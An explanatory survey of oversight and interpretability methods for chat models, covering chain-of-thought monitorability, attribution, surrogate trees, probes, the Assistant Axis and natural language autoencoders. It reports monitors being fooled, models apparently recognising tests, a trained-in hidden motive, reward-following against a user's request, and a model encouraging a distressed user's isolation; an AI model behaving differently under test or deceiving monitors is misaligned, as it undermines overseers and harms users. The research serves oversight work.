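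People who say that written reasoning makes a system transparent may mean different things. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues distinguish four properties and argue that evidence for one is not evidence for another. Their two case studies show how one property can be present without another. A monitor here is a person or program that reads a model's output to detect some behaviour.

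| Property | What it means | Security case | Expert-hint case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | An observer can read the reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Faithfulness | The reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer | Some evidence | Not established |
| Locatable mechanism | Researchers can find a compact part of the network that controls the behaviour | Not tested | Not found in seven attempts |
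| Monitorability | A monitor detects the behaviour better than a simple baseline | No, for exact grading | Yes |

In the first case, a DeepSeek model checked 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Li and colleagues identified a pattern in the model's activations that accompanied the step of naming a vulnerability, and suppressed it. This changed the model's verdict on 15 of 59 tasks, while suppressing random patterns of the same kind changed it on 5 to 11. This is some evidence, though not much, that something corresponding to the written step influences the answer.

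Yet the monitor did badly. It consisted of three OpenAI models, which graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Although they were given the code, the reasoning, the answer and even a reference answer, their exact accuracy was 42%. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the DeepSeek model's analysis included the claim that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim sounds expert but is wrong, because all the functions involved stop at the same character. All three monitors accepted it, while human experts rejected it.

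In the second case, the researchers added a note to factual questions saying that an expert, such as a Stanford professor, favoured a particular wrong option. The model had correctly linked a speech by Pope Urban II to pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes after such a note. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into changed and unchanged answers, but a rule based only on the final answer would have done just as well, so the reasoning did not improve its accuracy. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of cases, but a mention doesn't show how the note affected the answer.

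Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about written reasoning should list each link the claim depends on and say whether someone has tested it. They apply this to a university that wants to use the DeepSeek model as a tutor. On their evidence, the university may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. Until someone edits the reasoning and checks whether the answers change, the university may treat the answers as based on the reasoning only provisionally. It should not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

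Training can also affect these properties differently. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers train models to write less of it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by whether the reasoning lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, which is close to the foresight a clinician would want. By this measure, most of the shortened reasoning became less faithful. But when something added to the question had swayed the answer, the shortened reasoning revealed it about as often as the longer reasoning had. Some methods cut the length by 40% to 65% without any loss of faithfulness.

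Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, take the monitor's point of view and list five conditions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex problems.
2. People can read the text.
3. The text is faithful to the computation behind the answer.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour when it reads the text.
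5. The monitor does better with the text than it would by watching only what the model does.

Li and colleagues' security case failed the fourth condition, and their expert-hint case failed the fifth. The third condition can fail in more than one way. A model may write a justification for an answer it had already reached, or it may need to produce the text to compute the answer even though the words do not describe the computation. In the second situation, deleting the text would make the answer worse, so a crude intervention test would suggest that the text matters even though its content still misled the reader.

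The first condition is also becoming less secure. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a measure for each condition. Each of the three leading companies omits some of these measures, but every measure has been reported by at least one company.

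### What the user sees

Chatbot users often see something other than the text the model wrote. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels: the internal computation, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation written for the user. Each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortions.

Companies differ in how much of their models' reasoning they release. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), OpenAI gives outside developers only summaries, as a deliberate safety measure. Anthropic's interface can return the raw reasoning, a summary, or no readable reasoning at all. Google displays the reasoning in one of its own tools but sends other companies' programs only a coded signature, which they can send back to continue the conversation. A patient using a health app sees at most the reasoning that the app's makers choose to pass on.

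A summary is shorter and easier to read, but it may omit the parts an overseer most needs. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Ping and colleagues used passages of this kind, in which the model went back over its own answer, as their warning sign. The summary "the model reconsidered the evidence and agreed with the user" would be accurate, but an overseer could no longer count the sentences in which the model did so. Ping and colleagues worked with open models partly because commercial services do not provide the complete reasoning.

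Some systems generate remarks for the user while the reasoning continues unseen. A voice assistant that reasons silently for many seconds can seem to have stopped working. In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, fill the silence with a second, much smaller model that speaks short progress remarks. It makes the first remark right after the user's question, before the main model has done any reasoning, so only later remarks draw on that reasoning. Ao and colleagues state that the remarks are "not intended to expose the full chain of thought", although the name "think-aloud" might suggest otherwise to a listener.

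Although these remarks are not the reasoning behind the main model's reply, they can affect it. The system adds each spoken remark to the text from which the main model writes its final answer, and the researchers rewrote the answers in their training data to agree with the remarks. If the small model told the sleepless user that her tablets were probably to blame, that remark would push the main model somewhat towards saying the same, even if its own reasoning had since moved on to another cause.

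## Explanations attached to an opaque model

Written reasoning comes before the reply and can affect it. With other explanations, the network produces its reply as usual, and a separate method highlights the words that mattered, lists keywords for the reply, or fits a simpler model that imitates the network. Editing such an explanation usually doesn't change the reply, so for the intervention test, a tester edits the conversation instead and checks whether the network responds as the explanation would lead a reader to expect.

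### Which words mattered

Some dialogue systems pick a reply from a list instead of writing one. A dual encoder turns the conversation and each candidate reply into lists of numbers, then picks the candidate whose numbers match best. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Interpretability of Dual-Encoder Models for Dialogue Response Suggestions*, built a version that also highlights the words behind the match. It computes a similarity $S_{ij}$ between each word $i$ of the conversation and each word $j$ of the candidate, and gives word $i$ the value

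$$a_i = \max_j \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{S_{ik}}}.$$

A second step of the same kind turns these values into weights that add up to 1. The model treats the candidate's words the same way and uses both sets of weights to calculate the match.

In one example, a speaker worries about a son who hates him and about his divorced parents, and the reply is that being with kids perhaps helps with depression. An early version highlighted "about" and "perhaps", from which a developer would conclude that the model was relying on filler words. The researchers then added a penalty for leaving useful information in words with low weights. In a conversation about unkind friends, this brought the highlights closer to what the researchers expected, such as "nerd" and "friends" in the conversation and "math" and "science" in the reply. The full model ranked the right reply first among 20 candidates 38.1%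 of the time, versus 35.2% for a plain dual encoder.

Unlike most highlights, these weights are used in the model's decision, but it is easy to infer too much from them. When the model applies them, the numbers for each word also contain information about its neighbours. The researchers reduced this problem by adding each word's original numbers back in. The weights also can't differ much. If the similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, and the reply has ten words, $a_i$ must lie between 0.10 and about 0.45. No word of the conversation can then have more than about 1.4 times the weight of another ($e^{0.35}$), however dark its highlight. Li and colleagues judged the highlights by intuition and left a rigorous test to future work.

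A more direct method is to remove words and see what happens. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, did this for models that write their own replies. The importance of conversation word $x_i$ for reply word $y_j$ is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[\log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x} \cup \{x_i\}, y_{<j}) - \log P(y_j \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<j})\right],$$

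where $\tilde{x}$ is a random selection of the other conversation words and $y_{<j}$ is the reply so far. The average over selections matters because words can stand in for each other. If a user mentions both "tablets" and "prednisolone", deleting either one may barely affect a reply about medication, though deleting both would.

The researchers tested several ways to score how important each word in a message is. They showed people only the highest-scoring 20% of the words and asked them to pick the real reply from four options.

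| How the words were chosen | Correct reply picked |
|---|---|
| At random | 36.15% |
| Attention weights | 34.75% |
| LIME, an established removal method | 46.37% |
| The formula above | 56.03% |

Attention weights, which many highlighted displays are based on, did no better than choosing words at random. But people can pass this test by recognising the topic, so it can't establish that the model used the words, only that they are informative. In a second test, on the model itself, deleting the highest-scoring words made the reply less likely, and the formula did 12.8% better on this measure than its closest counterpart.

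These scores explain the probability of a reply that a human wrote. Someone investigating a harmful reply from the model would have to apply the formula to that reply instead.

Long conversations add another difficulty, because a reply may rest on an earlier reply that itself rested on something else. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example in which an airline's agent tells a customer that the travel insurance will pay a full refund. The claim goes back to the customer's health reason and an insurance entry in the booking record, which the agent had combined in an earlier message. But a single pass of attribution scored a notice confirming the cancellation highest, although that notice doesn't mention insurance.

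Tokengeist repeats the attribution on each earlier message from the agent until it reaches outside input, such as a user's message. Across four open models, this raised the share of "true" sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models identified the true sources, and people checked samples. A turn counted as a true source if it contained the necessary information, but, as with quotations from a guideline, this does not prove that the agent used it.

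### Keywords beside the reply

Instead of looking back at the conversation, a developer can train a model to show roughly what it is about to write. Dey and Desarkar (2025), in *BoK*, add a small network that predicts the keywords of the coming reply. For training, a program extracts keywords from human replies, such as "roses" and "cost" from a question about the price of roses. If $\phi$ is the model's internal summary of the conversation and $K$ the set of keywords, training minimises

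$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} - \lambda \sum_{w \in K} \log p(w \mid \phi).$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the keywords. Earlier models had to predict every word of the reply, so their top predictions were mostly punctuation and common words such as "you".

Dey and Desarkar print the eight likeliest keywords, some of them fragments of words, beside each reply. These are three of their examples:

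| Other speaker's message | Some of the predicted keywords | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Roses are only $20 a dozen | sounds, dozen, bad, expensive, good, deal | Calls it a good deal and takes a dozen |
| Prefers sports to horror films | work, love, sports, gym | Loves to lift weights |
| Suggests red roses | roses, red, sounds, good | Doesn't like red roses at all |

They present the first example as an overlap and the second as a match in theme. In the third, the keywords fit the topic but suggest the opposite attitude.

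Displaying eight keywords as if they were equal hides the differences in their probabilities. In the rose-buying example, "bad" (0.083) and "expensive" (0.067) were both more likely than "good" (0.049) and "deal" (0.022), so the list would have suited a refusal just as well. Where the model did refuse, "sounds" and "good" had probabilities of only about 0.02 and 0.01, far below "red" at 0.21. Keywords also tend to leave out words such as "not", so "stop the tablets tonight" and "don't stop the tablets tonight" could produce the same list.

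The keywords and the reply both depend on $\phi$, but the model does not use the keywords to generate the reply. If a clinician deleted "roses" from the list, the reply would stay the same. The list is better understood as a partial summary of $\phi$, much like the output of a probe that the developers trained together with the model.

The extra training improved the replies. With DialoGPT, an early chat model, judges preferred the keyword version in 46% of comparisons on everyday dialogues and the all-words version in 34%. Dey and Desarkar did not count how often the keywords agreed with the reply, or change $\phi$ to see whether the two would change together.

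### From network to tree to sentence

A stand-in model, or surrogate, imitates a network's decisions in a form that people can read. The idea dates back at least to the 1990s, when a method called TREPAN extracted decision trees from neural networks (*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, 2026). *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot that talks with a group. At each turn, the network decides whether the robot should speak, whether to address one person or everyone, and which dialogue act to perform. In recorded conversations from a shopping mall, one version's first choice of act and addressee matched the robot's actual behaviour 63% of the time, compared with 21% for the better of two language models.

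To explain the network, the researchers record its choices and train decision trees to make the same choices from the same input. There is a separate tree for each stage of the decision. One published example goes like this:

1. The system describes the conversation in numbers, including who spoke in recent turns, whom they addressed, which acts they performed, and how much each person has spoken overall.
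2. The network chooses to address everyone, to continue the topic instead of starting a new one, and to ask a follow-up question.
3. Three trees reach the same three choices through 5, 8 and 6 yes-or-no checks, or 19 in total.
4. GPT-5.4 turns the 19 checks into two short paragraphs, under instructions to include at most two features for clarity.

Meaning can be lost at more than one step. The numbers in step 1 leave out what people said, so if someone had just mentioned a bereavement, the explanation could still refer only to turns, acts and speaking time. In step 3, a tree may make a different choice from the network, or make the same choice on a different basis.

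The example shows the losses in step 4. GPT-5.4 wrote that the robot had already spoken to both participants at once, but the path records only that an earlier turn was addressed to everyone, not who was speaking. It also wrote that the robot had received a lot of the group's attention. This was true, but the tree had checked only whether the attention was above a level 0.9 standard deviations below average, so a robot receiving average attention would have taken the same branch. GPT-5.4 then added that the robot wanted to keep attention shared, a motive that appears in none of the checks.

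The fourth loss is that the explanation does not cover the wording of the live robot's sentences. Another language model writes each sentence after the decision, based on the chosen act and addressee.

In an online study, 20 participants preferred these staged explanations to explanations from a single tree by 45 choices to 23. Neither kind helped them predict what the robot would do.

### What 95% agreement leaves out

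The usual measure of a stand-in is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it agrees with the original. If $f$ is the network, $g$ the stand-in and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the test cases,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Nigro and colleagues report no such figure for their trees.

Suppose a tree agrees with a counselling network on 95% of 1,000 turns. On the other 50, the tree's path leads to a decision the network did not make. These errors may be concentrated in one kind of turn. If the network refers the user to emergency help on 40 turns, a tree with no branch for emergencies could get all 40 wrong, along with 10 others, and still have 95% fidelity. Training may well produce such a tree, because adding a branch for a rare decision makes the tree longer and raises its overall agreement only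 slightly. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe this trade-off between simplicity and fidelity in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, and note that it becomes easier when the simpler model has to cover fewer cases.

In real data, disagreements between an opaque model and the simpler stand-in used to explain it cluster in certain groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fitted stand-ins to models that predicted income, exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity, or how closely a stand-in matches the model, was up to 21% lower than average for disadvantaged groups. None of these models held conversations, but a chatbot's stand-in could similarly have lower fidelity for people who write in a second language or describe rare symptoms.

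A developer can reduce the danger by running both models on every turn and withholding the explanation when they disagree. Nobody would then read a path to the wrong decision, but the 40 emergencies would have no explanation. *ReasonX* (2026) describes another option, which is to give each path through the tree its own fidelity. This would expose a path that is often wrong, but it would not help if the emergencies were spread thinly over paths that mostly handle ordinary turns.

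The stand-in may also miss the cases where the network outperforms simpler models. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found stand-ins that closely matched a network's numerical predictions but lost the accuracy that made the network worth using. Some predicted real outcomes less accurately than simple models trained directly on the data.

Even on the 950 turns where the tree and the network agree, they may do so for different reasons. The tree might recommend a follow-up question because the user's message was short, while the network recommends one because the message mentioned tablets. If short messages and mentions of tablets usually occur together, fidelity will still be high. A tester could distinguish the two reasons by trying a long message about tablets and a short one about the weather.

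### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using such explanations to justify opaque models where the stakes are high. If an explanation matched the original model completely, people could use the explanation and discard the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. People who troubleshoot the system must also check two models instead of one.

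Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists fitted a simpler model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the simpler model could use race to imitate the predictions of a program that does not use it. She would call such models summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

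She also disputes that opaque models are more accurate than interpretable ones, at least for data with meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as accurately.

This objection applies strongly to HiBRIDGE, whose inputs are such features. Nigro and colleagues did not test a tree trained directly on the recorded conversations. If one had performed as well as the network, it could have run the robot, and the path taken through the tree would have been the actual basis for each of the robot's choices. The objection applies less strongly to a general chatbot, because systems that are readable by design, such as DAISY, cover much less of what people want to discuss. Rudin's proposed mandate allows for this, since it would ban an opaque model only where a readable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal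 would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are.

A hospital that already licenses a chatbot could give Rudin a more practical reply, which is that it cannot redesign the model or see inside it, so a stand-in may be the only general account it can get. That account may still be inaccurate. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open language models could stand in for closed ones on yes-or-no reading questions. The researchers compared how strongly the models favoured each answer, then compared the effects of deleting one sentence at a time. For the median pair of an open and a closed model, one model's preferences accounted for 67% of the variation in the other's, but its deletion effects accounted for only 40% of the variation in the other's. Models that agreed on an answer often relied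 on different sentences.

The hospital can also run deletion tests on the chatbot itself, without a second model or access to the chatbot's internals. These tests cover only the conversations that staff try. A tree offers more general rules, but they may be wrong in untested cases.

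## Reading and steering the model's internal activity

A hospital can run deletion tests on a chatbot it only licenses. Someone with the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can also record its activations during a conversation, infer a chosen property from them, and change them before the model produces its next word.

### A direction, a reading and a push

Each activation is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Suppose a model used lists of only two numbers. A researcher records the activation at the end of each user's message in conversations with lay people and with health professionals. The lay people's activations average (1, 0) and the professionals' average (4, 4). The arrow from the first average to the second is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing the arrow by its length gives a direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

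A new user then asks about her steroid tablets, and the activation is $h = (3, 1)$. Its projection onto $v$ measures how far along the direction it lies:

$$\langle h, v \rangle = 3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.6.$$

The average projection is 0.6 for lay users and 5.6 for professionals, so the halfway point is 3.1, and this user's projection of 2.6 falls just on the lay side. This is the simplest form of probe. In practice, training usually picks the direction and cut-off that best separate labelled examples, and a logistic function converts the projection's distance from the cut-off into a probability. Here the probability that the user is a professional would be $1/(1 + e^{3.1 - 2.6})$, or about 0.38.

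Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. Adding $2v$ gives (4.2, 2.6), with a projection of 4.6, well on the professional side. The model continues its computation from the changed numbers, and the researcher checks whether the reply would now suit a doctor. This is the same intervention test as before, except that the researcher changes an activation instead of a dialogue act.

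Real models use the same arithmetic on longer lists. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers, and the model computes one list for every token at every layer.

### Information the model does not use

A probe with high accuracy can read a property from the model's internal activity, but the model may not use that property. The probe may even have learned the task by itself: *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this by giving words random labels. If the probe learns those just as easily, its original accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

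Information in the activations may have no effect on the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small models that process strings of brackets. Probes could read three quantities from these models: the depth of nesting, a distance, and which bracket was on top of the stack, meaning the last one opened and not yet closed. Removing the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the model's access to the top bracket made performance collapse.

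Larger models show a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for true and false statements into simpler components, then removes some of the matching components from the model. Removing those most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing a set chosen partly by how active each component was, and even that set changed it only 17.6% of the time.

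### TalkTuner

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a system for ordinary users. It uses probes to show users what LLaMa2Chat-13B has inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and steering to let them change those inferences.

Chen and colleagues had no real conversations with labelled users, so they used language models to generate 13,900 conversations. To read an attribute, they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and applied a probe to the activation at its end. The added sentence prompts the model to make an inference it might not otherwise have made. For steering, they trained a second set of probes, called control probes, on activations at the end of the user's message, where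 the model is about to answer the request. They did this because earlier research had found directions that changed models' behaviour more effectively than the direction that best read a property.

To test steering on each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered in opposite directions, and GPT-4 had to match the two answers to the two kinds of user. Guessing would succeed about half the time.

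| Attribute | Reading accuracy, reading probe | Reading accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes detected properties more accurately, but the control probes were better at changing the model's replies. A developer who picked probes by accuracy alone would therefore have chosen the less effective ones for steering.

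Steering sometimes changed the model's factual claims as well as its style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it falsely claimed that there were no direct flights. A user without the dashboard would have had no reason to suspect that her apparent income had affected the answer.

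The dashboard starts with every attribute at "unknown", then shows the top guess for each with a percentage. The percentage is the probe's confidence, which may not match anything the model computes. A user can in effect run her own intervention test by pinning an attribute, for example setting "male" to 100%, and having the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

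A probe can be wrong about a user yet correctly show what the model has inferred about them. Chen and colleagues repeatedly saw such errors match how the chatbot treated the user. One man, for example, kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as female.

Nearly half the participants found biased behaviour by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got eight days after lowering the setting for his socioeconomic status. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to "male" said it made her sad that the best settings did not match her own profile. Ten participants tied their trust in the chatbot to whether it had inferred their traits correctly. That is a doubtful basis for trust, since a chatbot can infer a user's age correctly and still give bad advice. Several also found it uncomfortable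 to see themselves classified.

The participants were mostly students and researchers, and the model is now old. TalkTuner also reads only four attributes, which its designers chose in advance. For a health chatbot, how the model is behaving may matter more than what it has inferred about the user.

### Building the Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to play one character, a helpful assistant, but the models can play many others. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved away from that character. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in five steps:

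1. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five instructions for playing each one, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
2. The model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses for each role.
3. A second language model judged how fully each response played the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not play it sufficiently.
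4. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get one point for each role. They did the same for the model's default behaviour, with neutral instructions or none.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the default point.

If $\bar{h}$ is the default average and $r_1, \dots, r_K$ are the points for the fully played roles, the axis is

$$\bar{h} - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k.$$

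This axis is the arrow between two averages from the two-number example, on a larger scale. Roles near the assistant end include consultant and reviewer, while ghost and bard are far from it. The axis also roughly matches the direction along which the roles differ most, so it is not just a product of how the researchers set up the subtraction.

Steering models along the axis confirmed that it affects their behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering models towards the assistant end made them less likely to comply with harmful requests disguised as role-play.

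### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues then tracked this projection through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three models tested and with each of the three models that played the user.

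Most of the drift seems to follow what the user has just written rather than build up by itself. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous reply's. Readings were low after emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and high after practical questions. In one conversation, a series of practical questions returned Qwen to its default range after a role-play prompt had moved it away.

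The researchers had models play a role for one turn, then asked an unrelated harmful question. Models farther from the assistant on the axis (a lower reading) tended to give harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the axis does not measure harm directly, because the "angel" and "demon" roles lie about equally far from the assistant, and of these two roles, models complied often only when playing the demon.

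In one conversation, a simulated user in emotional distress became attached to Llama. Llama's replies were cautious at first, but as its projection fell, they began to describe the relationship as special. When the user spoke of giving up all other contact and leaving the world behind, Llama missed the emergency and encouraged the idea. A clinician watching the projection would have seen it decline over several turns before the dangerous reply.

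### Capping the activations

Constant steering towards the assistant could damage ordinary replies, so Lu and colleagues push only when the projection falls below a floor $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, 0).$$

They call this activation capping. With the earlier direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a floor of 3, the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6, which is 0.4 too low. The formula adds $0.4v$, giving (3.24, 1.32), which has a projection of 3. An activation with a projection of 4.6 would not change. In the real models, the researchers capped activations at neighbouring layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

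Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's own summary) on 1,100 role-play prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. If a prompt worked 80% of the time, it would still work 32% of the time after a 60% cut. Lu and colleagues also chose the floor and the layers based on results from these same kinds of test, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

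They replayed the distressed user's messages with capping on. Llama still offered support, but it suggested contact with other people and recognised the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress. This is good evidence that the drop along the axis contributed to the original reply, because the user's messages were identical. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of conversations, with simulated users and models that were not at the frontier. Nobody has measured how often capping prevents this kind of reply.

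A floor set in English may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Spanish was closest to English at 0.911 and Swahili was furthest at 0.378, although two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary behaviour already fell below the English floor, so enforcing that floor would alter harmless replies too. A monitor calibrated in English could likewise report drift in a normal Swahili conversation.

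### Drift measured from behaviour alone

Researchers can also look for drift without reading the model's internal activity. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied a session at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language is, and deleted the copy so that the question could not affect the session. A judge model scored the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). They compared this with the answer to the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

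In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real work than after the filler. Drift usually appeared early and did not build up. Among models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

The two studies measured different moments, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that coding keeps models near the assistant end. Lu and colleagues read the activations while the model was answering coding questions. Ding and colleagues stopped the coding and asked a personal question, a kind of message that lowers the projection anyway. Their sessions were also far longer, up to 9,643 steps. Some of what they count as drift is harmless, such as naming Python as a favourite language.

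Behavioural scores have their own weakness because someone has to judge the answers. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but the averages from all five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so the judges disagreed even on its sign. They agreed more closely on which models drift more.

Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen back along the published Assistant Axis after it had drifted. The projection recovered smoothly as they steered more strongly, but the behavioural score did not, and if anything it fell. An operator watching only the projection would therefore have wrongly concluded that the assistant had recovered. They tried only one layer and a few strengths, so other settings might work. Adding a short written reminder to the conversation that the model was an AI assistant did restore the score on nearly all the models they tested.

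### Turning activations into sentences

Probes and axes only measure properties that researchers have chosen in advance. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead describe an activation in open-ended text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two additional copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs $z$. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone.

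Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so training scores the round trip. It minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right],$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the smaller the distance. Neither receives any reward for a true or readable description. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another model, and then penalise the verbalizer for straying too far from that style.

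The reported score is the share of variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions recover. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The readings helped solve a practical problem with Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the cause, because the readings referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". This led them to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

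The method can also reveal when a model treats a conversation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. These percentages are better for comparison than as absolute rates, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count a conversation if any one of 50 sampled tokens shows a sign. The results matter for safety testing because a chatbot that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently with patients.

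In another trial, an automated auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these readings and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The reconstructor can turn an edited description back into activations, so researchers can test whether the edit changes the model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of the first line, the description of the model's activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

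That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second test used an edit that didn't name the expected answer. The user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the reading made odd numbers much more common. The behaviour in this toy example was fragile and did not reappear through Anthropic's public interface.

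### False statements in the readings

The readings contain many false statements. One reading for the carrot rhyme included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur across neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check important findings by another method.

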